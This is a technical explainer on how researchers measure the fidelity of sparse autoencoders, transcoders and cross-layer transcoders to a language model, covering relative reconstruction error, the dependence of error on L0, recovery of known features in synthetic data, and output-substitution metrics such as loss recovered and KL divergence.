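# Measuring how faithfully sparse feature decompositions reproduce a language model's outputs

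## What a sparse feature decomposition is and what it can be checked against

A sparse feature decomposition rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, train these decompositions because the model's own neurons are hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The main kinds of decomposition are sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders. All of them are approximations, so their users need to know how closely they follow the original model.

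Published checks often report a few numbers together. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports three in one sentence, each measuring something different. A new program for running cross-layer transcoders matches an existing one on "90/90" top-10 features, with a maximum relative error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is 0.070 while the program injects features into the model.

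### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, one of the open models in Jacopin's experiments, has 26 layers and uses vectors of 2,304 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, by adding to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from that token and earlier ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the results (these are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of layer *l* roughly as follows, leaving out normalisation:

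$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x_{\text{pre}}^{l} + \text{attention}^{l}(x_{\text{pre}}^{l}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l})$$

Both steps add to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the parts before it. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the next-token distribution, which is the model's probability for each possible next token.

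The word "activation" can refer to any of several vectors in a layer, which often causes mistakes. The residual stream before the MLP, the MLP's output and the residual stream after the MLP are different vectors of the same length, so software will accept any of them without an error. The hook point is the exact place where a program reads or changes an activation. Architectures also differ in what the MLP takes as input. In Pythia models, it is the vector from before attention, because attention and the MLP run in parallel.

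### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activation *x* at one hook point and tries to reproduce it from a small number of features. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, with "act" for the activation function, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \text{act}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

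Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one feature. Its dot product with *x*, plus a bias, gives the feature's pre-activation, which the activation function turns into a non-negative activation. Each column of W_dec is the decoder vector of one feature. The reconstruction is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. There are far more features than dimensions in *x*. The SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, for example, have about 131,000 features.

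The activation function determines which features are active. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. JumpReLU also zeroes positive values below a threshold learned separately for each feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest. Suppose four features have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.1, 0.4 and −1.2. ReLU leaves three of them active, JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 leaves two, and TopK with *k* = 1 leaves one. The average number of active features per token is called L0.

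Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction, usually together with a penalty on feature activity. Early ReLU SAEs penalised the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), which shrinks the features that should stay on as well as removing those that should be off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead penalise the number of active features directly, and the JumpReLU threshold can then remove weak activations without shrinking strong ones. TopK needs no penalty because *k* fixes the sparsity in advance.

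### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder can use the same two equations with a different training target. It takes an MLP's input and is trained to match the MLP's output. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper for a large open collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, states that "Transcoders are not autoencoders". An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a per-layer transcoder can replace the MLP's step in the computation because it approximates the MLP's output from the same input.

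Transcoders are useful for tracing how features affect one another. Dunefsky and colleagues show that an earlier transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one, at the same token, is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. The effect of one SAE feature on another across an ordinary MLP cannot be split this way, because it varies with everything else in the MLP's input.

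Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) extend the idea to the whole stack. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With *x^l* for the activation that the encoder reads at layer *l* and *y^l* for the output of that layer's MLP, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l})$$

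$$\hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\,a^{l'}$$

In a cross-layer transcoder, the reconstruction of layer 10's MLP output draws on features from layers 1 to 10. Each feature has one encoder direction but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. For a 26-layer model, this requires 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders. This design lets a feature whose influence persists through many layers appear once in the resulting circuit, instead of as a near-copy at every layer.

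TopK is ambiguous in a CLT, because the *k* features could be chosen from each layer separately or from all layers together. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses from all layers together. It ranks each of a token's features by its activation times the combined size of its decoder vectors, and keeps a fixed number across the whole model. L0 can also be counted per layer or across the model. An L0 of 360 in the paper's 36-layer CLT means 360 features in total, or an average of ten per layer.

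### Why the reconstruction is lossy and the features are not unique

Exact reconstruction is easy if sparsity doesn't matter. An SAE with a ReLU encoder can copy any activation *x* perfectly if it has two features for each coordinate, one for the positive part and one for the negative part. On Gemma 2 2B this would take 4,608 features, with about 2,304 of them active on every token. These features would explain nothing, since they would just be the original coordinates split by sign.

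Requiring few active features rules out this solution and introduces error. If only 50 features can be active, the reconstruction must be a combination of 50 decoder vectors (plus the constant), and an activation in 2,304 dimensions will rarely equal such a combination exactly. A larger dictionary offers more combinations, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that for a fixed dictionary size and training method, greater sparsity typically reduces fidelity. Transcoders have the further difficulty that their features must also approximate the MLP's nonlinear function.

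The loss is still large in current CLTs. The best method in Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, activates 360 of roughly 1.2 million features per token and leaves about 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over layers. The unexplained share varies widely between layers. When every layer gets ten active features, it is above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer.

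A good fit would not determine which features are the right ones, because different decompositions can fit equally well. Some of these differences are harmless. Reordering the features does not change the reconstruction, and neither does doubling a feature's encoder direction and bias while halving its decoder vector in a ReLU SAE. This rescaling does double the feature's activation, so activation sizes are comparable only under a shared convention.

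Dictionaries can contain different features and still do equally well on the training objective. For example, if activations spread evenly over all directions in a plane, rotating a dictionary of several directions in that plane by any angle changes the features but not the average error or the L0.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder direction and its decoder vector both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. They attribute this to the many local optima in the training loss. Many of the unshared features had sensible explanations,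 so a feature that makes sense to a human reader may still be absent when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

More recent evidence suggests the problem is milder, at least for a small model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and they matched decoder vectors only. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. This unstable group still occupied much the same subspace each time, as in the rotation example, and removing its features damaged the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones. So most of what matters for reconstruction is the same across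 runs, but part of the remainder is divided into features differently each time.

### Four comparisons

There is therefore no known correct decomposition to check against. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that evaluation is hard because ground-truth labels do not exist. Researchers can instead compare a decomposition, or the program that runs it, with something else. Four such comparisons recur in the literature, and each supports a different claim.

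Comparing the outputs of two programs that run the same decomposition tests the software. Given the same weights and inputs, the programs should produce the same numbers up to rounding. The documentation of *candle-mi 0.1.12*, an interpretability library for the Rust programming language, describes such a check, which compares the indices and activations of the ten most active features with stored results from a Python script. These checks are useful because software can affect results. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that a change in the underlying software moved one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights. But the checks don't measure the quality of the decomposition, and an SAE with random weights would pass if both programs ran it correctly.

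Training optimises reconstruction error, which is the distance between the original model's activation or MLP output and the decomposition's approximation of it. Measuring this error can also expose mistakes that other checks miss. Jacopin's earlier code had fed a cross-layer transcoder the residual stream from after the MLP, and three rhyme-related features appeared to be active. Checks on the decoder side had not caught the mistake, but reconstructing the MLP output from that vector was worse than predicting zero. With the vector from before the MLP, the reconstruction pointed in nearly the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.945 at layer 25), and all three features had an activation of exactly zero.

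A low reconstruction error is useful mainly if the rest of the model responds to the reconstruction as it would to the real activation. To test this, researchers run the original model twice on the same text, once unchanged and once with an activation or an MLP output replaced by its reconstruction. They then compare the next-token distributions, or the loss, which measures how well each run predicts the actual next token. This substitution test gives more weight to errors that later layers amplify and less to errors that have little effect on them, but it does not show how the model produced the output.

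The last and hardest of the four comparisons is between the decomposition's computation and the original model's. Suppose the original model computes an intermediate result in layer 3 and uses it in layer 9 to work out the answer. A CLT feature at layer 3 could instead write the answer directly into layer 9, and the outputs might still be identical on the training data. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that cancel every reconstruction error, so that all activations and logits equal those of the original model. They caution that the two models may still work by different mechanisms. To test this, they perturb both in the same way and measure how far the responses agree, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. They liken the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with the original function at the chosen point and can diverge away from it.

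## Relative reconstruction error

Researchers usually report reconstruction error relative to the size of the target, the vector that the decomposition is trained to match. There are several ways to do this, and the same reconstructions can have an error of 1.5% by one formula and 25% by another. (Jacopin's maximum relative error is a different quantity, because it compares two programs.)

### Five measures of the same reconstruction

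Let *x_t* be the target at token *t* and *x̂_t* its reconstruction. E_t stands for the average over all tokens in the evaluation, and ‖*v*‖ for the L2 norm of a vector, which is its ordinary length. The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE):

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}_t\,\|\hat{x}_t - x_t\|^2$$

MSE depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every target and reconstruction quadruples it without changing how good the fit is. Some programs also divide by the number of coordinates, which makes the result 2,304 times smaller on Gemma 2 2B. MSE is therefore hard to compare across layers or models. For example, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos et al., 2026) reports the same MSE of 0.0018 for two CLTs that explain 91.2% and 93.7% of the variance.

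The other measures have no units:

$$\text{normalised squared error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t\|\hat{x}_t - x_t\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_t\|x_t\|^2} \qquad \text{norm ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t\|\hat{x}_t - x_t\|}{\mathbb{E}_t\|x_t\|}$$

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t\|\hat{x}_t - x_t\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_t\|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2} \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\hat{x}_t \cdot x_t}{\|\hat{x}_t\|\,\|x_t\|}\right]$$

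FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, and *x̄* is the average target. Explained variance, also written R², is 1 − FVU. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one that does only as well as always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse.

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Two tokens have targets (3, 4) and (1.8, 2.4), with lengths 5 and 3. Their reconstructions are (2.7, 3.6) and (2.1, 2.8). Both errors have length 0.5, but the first reconstruction is too short and the second is too long. The average target is (2.4, 3.2), and each target is a distance of 1 from it.

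| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | average of 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Norm ratio | 0.5 / 4 | 12.5% |
| Normalised squared error | 0.25 / 17 | 1.5% |
| FVU | 0.25 / 1 | 25% |
| Explained variance | 1 − 0.25 | 75% |
| Cosine similarity | all vectors are parallel | 1 |

The gap between 12.5% and 1.5% is mostly due to squaring, since the square root of 1.5% is about 12%. Similarly, a squared error of 1% corresponds to missing the target by about a tenth of its length.

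Cosine similarity is 1 here because it ignores length, so it cannot detect the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Values just below 1 can also correspond to large errors. If a reconstruction has cosine similarity *c* with its target, its error is at least √(1 − *c*²) of the target's length, even after the best possible rescaling. Jacopin found a cosine similarity of 0.945 at layer 25, which implies an error of at least 33% of the target's length.

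### The average activation and very long activations

FVU is so much higher than the normalised squared error in the example because the two targets have a lot in common. The average squared length of the targets splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\|x_t\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_t\|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2 + \|\bar{x}\|^2$$

In the example, the mean squared length of the activations is 17, which is the sum of their variance, 1, and the squared length of their average, 16. The normalised squared error divides by 17 and FVU divides by 1. An SAE can reproduce the average activation using only its constant term and no features. If it output (2.4, 3.2) for both tokens, its normalised squared error would be only 5.9% and its cosine similarity would still be 1, but its FVU would be 100% because it captured nothing about how the tokens differ. FVU is therefore usually more informative when activations have a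 large average.

The order of averaging and dividing also changes the result. The ratios above come from averaging over tokens first and then dividing. Dividing for each token first gives norm ratios of 10% and 16.7%, which average to 13.3% instead of 12.5%, and raises the normalised squared error from 1.5% to 1.9%. Dividing first weights every token equally, while averaging first gives more weight to tokens whose activations have larger norms. The same choice arises when researchers combine layers whose outputs differ in size.

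The difference is small in the example but can be very large in practice. In many transformers, a few tokens, often the first one in a text, have activations far longer than the rest. Suppose 999 tokens have activations of length 10 that average to zero, and the decomposition misses each by 5. One more token has an activation of length 1,000, and the decomposition misses it by 10. The squared error on each ordinary token is 25% of its squared length, but averaging the squared errors and squared lengths across tokens before dividing gives 2.3%. Explained variance is 97.7%, compared with 75% without the long token. The norm ratio changes much less, from 50% to 46%, because it doesn't square the lengths.

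A token with a long activation can also make a decomposition look much worse than it is on ordinary text. If the decomposition missed that activation completely, the normalised squared error would be 93%, with no change in the error on the other 999 tokens. A reported error is hard to interpret unless readers know whether the evaluation excluded such tokens.

### Why errors are comparable only at matched L0

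Error generally falls as L0 rises. It reaches zero for an SAE that copies its input by splitting each coordinate into its positive and negative parts. An error value is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding L0.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations, with 20 and then 100 active features per token. Explained variance rose from 0.897 to 0.947 for TopK. It rose from 0.799 to 0.891 for BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number per token can vary. A BatchTopK SAE with 100 active features would therefore look about as good as a TopK SAE with 20, although TopK scored clearly higher at both levels.

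The usual solution is to train each method at several values of L0, plot error against L0, and compare the curves. The dictionaries should also be the same size.

### Recent values

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report two of these measures for Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level even without searching through future moves. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders and its attention with a comparable sparse module. Each replacement module has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active on each square of the board. Every module has a norm ratio below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. For both measures, they averaged before dividing. Explained variance is lower for the attention modules in the middle layers.

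These two limits are compatible. Suppose a module had a norm ratio of exactly 0.3 and an explained variance of exactly 0.6, and its errors and outputs varied little in length. Its normalised squared error would be about 9% and its FVU 40%, which would happen if the squared length of the average output were a little over three-quarters of the average squared length. Reporting only the norm ratio could therefore hide a large unexplained share of the variation between positions.

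Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of language models with an L0 of 160. Explained variance was 0.852 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 0.887 at layer 19, and 0.805 at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same values to three decimal places. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT leaves 27% unexplained, more than any of these SAEs, but it has a different target and far fewer active features per layer, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

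A baseline makes a value like 0.852 easier to judge. Korznikov and colleagues also trained BatchTopK SAEs whose decoder vectors were fixed at random directions, so only the encoder and the constant terms were learned. Explained variance at layer 12 was still 0.570 when the directions were drawn to match the spread of the real activations. So an SAE can explain more than half of the variance by learning which random directions to use.

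In another baseline, the decoder vectors could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This baseline scored 0.785, which the paper treats as evidence that SAEs can do well with nearly random features. That conclusion seems too strong, because the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline with fixed directions is more convincing. Fully trained SAEs also had significantly higher explained variance than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, so training finds directions that help reconstruction.

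### Whether low error means correct features

Reconstruction error is a consistent measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four deliberately different SAEs and evaluated them at 28 points during training. No other quality metric separated the SAEs as clearly and consistently as mean squared error (MSE). With four much more similar SAEs, only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. But Chanin notes that a repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

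Low error could plausibly indicate correct features, because a dictionary with the wrong features should reconstruct the activations poorly if only a few features can be active. Researchers can test this on activations that they build from known features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, matching the size and sparsity of the true decomposition. When some directions were up to 20,000 times more common than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, because rare ones contribute little to the average error.

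The difference was larger when all directions were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 despite an explained variance of about 0.67. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

These recovery rates probably don't carry over to real language models, because twenty random directions in 100 dimensions overlap heavily. Their combined dot product with an unrelated direction is typically around 0.45, while an active feature contributes about 1 to the dot product with its own direction. With more than 3,000 inactive features, dozens will look as strong as a typical active one. If 160 random directions were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the interference would be only about 0.26, though this comparison is rough because real features are not random. The experiment still shows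 that SAEs with the same explained variance can differ greatly in how many true features they find.

An SAE with the wrong features can even have lower error than one with the correct features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from 50 orthogonal features, with 11 active on average and some tending to appear together. They trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one they built from the true features, also limited to 5. The trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88.

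The trained SAE achieved this by mixing correlated features. Suppose features A and B are orthogonal unit vectors, and B is present half of the time when A is. If the SAE can activate only its feature for A, a decoder vector equal to A leaves an average squared error of 0.5. Adding half of B to that vector lowers the error to 0.25, but the SAE's feature no longer represents A alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from the correct features even if it starts there. The SAE trained with an L0 of 11 found the true features, while the one trained with an L0 of 18 mixed some of them. Comparing methods at matched L0 is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because at the wrong L0 the method with the lower error may have the worse features.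 Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. They propose estimating it from how much the decoder vectors overlap, and conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

The ranking of methods can also reverse in more realistic artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, some of which are correlated or appear only when a more general feature does. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation, matched the true features best despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but matched the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions raised the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs but worsened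 their match with the true features, which suggests that these SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features.

Korznikov and colleagues got different results on the same benchmark. With 20 active features, TopK had the highest explained variance and the best match score, and Matryoshka had the lowest of both. The two papers used different match scores and training settings, which may explain why they disagree about Matryoshka SAEs. Higher explained variance seems to be some evidence of better features, but not enough to choose between methods that work in different ways.

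All of these tests use artificial activations, which may lack important properties of real ones. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead trained a small language model on short children's stories, and its own neurons can serve as the known features. The model has five layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and 8,192 neurons in each MLP. A TopK step allows only eight neurons per MLP to be active on each token. Each MLP output is therefore exactly a sum of eight neurons' output vectors, weighted by their activations, which is the kind of structure that SAEs assume.

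The neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer with the same loss. When a language model wrote a description of a neuron and used it to predict which text would activate that neuron, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary transformer.

The researchers then trained SAEs and transcoders with 8,192 features to reproduce the MLP output of the middle layer. For each neuron's output vector *u_i*, they found the most similar decoder vector *r_j* and averaged the similarities over all *N* neurons:

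$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,\cos(u_i, r_j)$$

A perfect match would score 1, while 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The errors in the table are normalised squared errors, and *k* is the number of active features.

| Sparsity rule | SAE error | SAE match | Transcoder error | Transcoder match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, *k* = 4 | 6.8% | 0.378 | 2.4% | 0.661 |
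| TopK, *k* = 8 | 3.6% | 0.464 | 0.9% | 0.709 |
| TopK, *k* = 16 | 2.5% | 0.469 | 0.7% | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 8 | 4.5% | 0.411 | 1.0% | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, *k* = 8 | 5.3% | 0.365 | 3.6% | 0.559 |

The SAEs' errors are only a few percent, but their match scores range from 0.365 to 0.469, closer to the random score than to a perfect one. Lower error almost always goes with a better match within each method, but error is a poor guide to match across methods. The SAE with 16 active features and the transcoder with four have nearly the same error, but their match scores are 0.469 and 0.661. Raising *k* from 8 to 16 cut the SAE's error by almost a third but barely improved its match.

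Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina attribute the transcoder's advantage to its task. An SAE receives only the MLP's output, which many different sets of vectors can reconstruct well. A transcoder also has to predict from the MLP's input which vectors to use and how strongly, which rules out many of these sets.

The transcoder may also have an advantage because it resembles this MLP. Both multiply by a matrix, keep the largest results and multiply by a second matrix. The transcoder stayed ahead when its sparsity rule or *k* differed from the MLP's, but the two were still similar in form. An ordinary MLP has no sparsity step, so the advantage could be smaller in a standard language model.

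## Change in the model's output when a reconstruction is substituted

The substitution test measures how much a model's predictions change when a reconstruction replaces the real activation. Researchers usually run it at one hook point at a time, because errors build up when every layer runs on reconstructions.

### Substituting at a single hook point

In the first run, the model processes the text normally and a program saves the next-token distribution at every position. In the second, the model runs normally up to the hook point, where the program replaces each position's activation with its SAE reconstruction. The remaining layers, with their original weights, then compute a new set of distributions from the reconstructions. For a per-layer transcoder, the program replaces the MLP's output instead.

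The program normally substitutes reconstructions at all positions at once. Attention in later layers uses earlier positions, so the prediction after token 100 depends on up to 100 reconstructions.

The model processes the same fixed text in both runs, so a changed prediction in the second run doesn't affect later inputs. During generation, a single changed token alters the input to every later step, so two runs with similar output distributions can still produce different texts.

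Many evaluations add a third run that deliberately damages the model to give the result a scale. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical version, which puts a vector of zeros at the hook point. The evaluation uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text, all held out from the SAE's training data. It excludes the padding tokens that fill up short passages.

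### Increase in loss and loss recovered

Let *P_t* be the original model's distribution at position *t*, *Q_t* the distribution after substitution, and *y_t* the token that actually comes next. The loss is the cross-entropy (CE), which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token:

$$\text{CE}_{\text{orig}} = \mathbb{E}_t[-\ln P_t(y_t)] \qquad \text{CE}_{\text{sub}} = \mathbb{E}_t[-\ln Q_t(y_t)]$$

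$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{sub}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens falls from 5.0% to 4.1%. An increase of 0.2 nats lowers this mean by 18%, whatever the original loss.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call this increase the splice cost. It is enough to compare SAEs at the same place in the same model. For example, Delisle and Tan found that a different way of handling the activations' dominant direction reduced the splice cost by up to 44% at the same sparsity.

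Papers more often report loss recovered, which compares the increase with the damage from an ablated run, usually the one with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{sub}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and one that reconstructs perfectly scores 100%. The score can also be negative, if the reconstruction raises the model's loss more than zeros would, or above 100%, if it lowers the loss.

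The score depends heavily on the ablated loss. It also has a namesake that uses no ablated run at all. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the increase by the original loss instead, and warns that the result is not the usual loss recovered. The same two losses, 3.0 and 3.2, can therefore produce quite different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
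| Increase in loss | 3.2 − 3.0 | 0.2 nats |
| Loss recovered, ablated loss of 11 | 7.8 / 8 | 97.5% |
| Loss recovered, ablated loss of 5 | 1.8 / 2 | 90% |
| Score relative to the original loss | 1 − 0.2 / 3.0 | 93.3% |

An ablated loss of 11 is realistic for the residual stream. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through the model erases everything the model has computed about the text so far, and guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Zeroing the output of one MLP or attention layer raises the loss much less, because the rest of the residual stream is still there.

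Scores from different hook points are hard to compare. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) predicts that residual-stream SAEs will have much higher scores than SAEs for single layers, even when they raise the loss more, and recommends reporting the raw losses as well. The paper generally targeted scores of about 80% for its own SAEs, which would be low for a residual-stream SAE but may correspond to a smaller increase in loss.

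Some researchers use a milder ablation. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces each activation with the batch average instead of zero, on the grounds that zeros push the model far outside its normal range and exaggerate the damage. The average is also a fairer comparison for an SAE, which can output a constant without using any features. The milder ablation lowers the ablated loss and therefore the score, so the same SAE can look worse with this method.

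A high loss recovered can also coincide with a large drop in capability. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a loss recovered of 98.2% for an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, but substituting the reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. If replacing the activations with zeros had raised the loss by 10 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, and a model that already predicts well needs much more training compute to improve by that amount.

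Equivalent training compute is probably the most meaningful of these scales, because it accounts for how hard the lost accuracy was to gain. But it requires a curve of loss against training compute for comparable models, and outside researchers often don't have one. The best simple alternative is to report the raw increase in loss together with the original loss.

### KL divergence and top-1 agreement

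The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can stay the same when the other tokens' probabilities change. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and substitution changes its distribution from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). If the first token is correct, the loss is 0.357 nats before and after substitution. The most probable token also stays the same, even though the second token's probability has halved and the third's has doubled.

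KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account. For one position, with the sum running over every token *v* in the vocabulary, it is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

In the example, the first token contributes zero, the second contributes 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139, and the third contributes 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.069. The total is 0.069 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

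KL is the average increase in loss when the next token is drawn at random from the original model's distribution. If that token is *v*, the loss at that position rises by ln *P*(*v*) − ln *Q*(*v*). In the example, the increase is 0 with probability 0.7, 0.693 with probability 0.2 and −0.693 with probability 0.1, which again averages 0.069.

ΔCE averages the same quantity over the tokens that occur in real text. Given enough text, the two measures would agree if the original model's probabilities were exactly right. They differ because the model is imperfect. A substitution that corrects some of the model's mistakes lowers the loss but still adds to the KL.

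KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the original model's distribution *P* gives two tokens 50% each, and the substituted run's distribution *Q* gives them 99% and 1%. KL(*P*‖*Q*) is 1.61 nats, while KL(*Q*‖*P*) is 0.64. With the original distribution first, the measure is most sensitive to tokens that are likely under the original model but very unlikely in the substituted run. This is the usual order for checking a decomposition. For example, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) use it to choose their training settings in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also include KL in the objective for fine-tuning some of their SAEs.

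KL can also be put on a scale from an ablated run. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives this version:

$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{sub}})}{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{zero}})}$$

Normalizing KL divergence against zero ablation has the same weakness as loss recovered, because the score depends on how much replacing the activations with zeros changes the model's output. A reconstruction with a KL of 0.2 nats scores 97.5% if zero ablation gives a KL of 8 nats, but 90% if it gives a KL of 2 nats.

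Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where the most probable token is the same in both runs. It is easy to understand and directly relevant when a program always picks the most probable token, but it is crude. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) counts as a disagreement although the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, while a larger change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), with a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, counts as agreement.

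### Averaging and the choice of text

A reported KL is nearly always an average over positions. A mean of 0.07 nats could come from a KL of 0.07 at every position, or from 7 nats at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere. The second case could be a serious failure on one kind of text, so the median and the highest percentiles are worth reporting too.

Averaging the change in loss over positions lets increases and decreases cancel. If substitution raises the loss by 1 nat at half of the positions and lowers it by 1 nat at the other half, ΔCE is zero. KL values do not cancel between positions.

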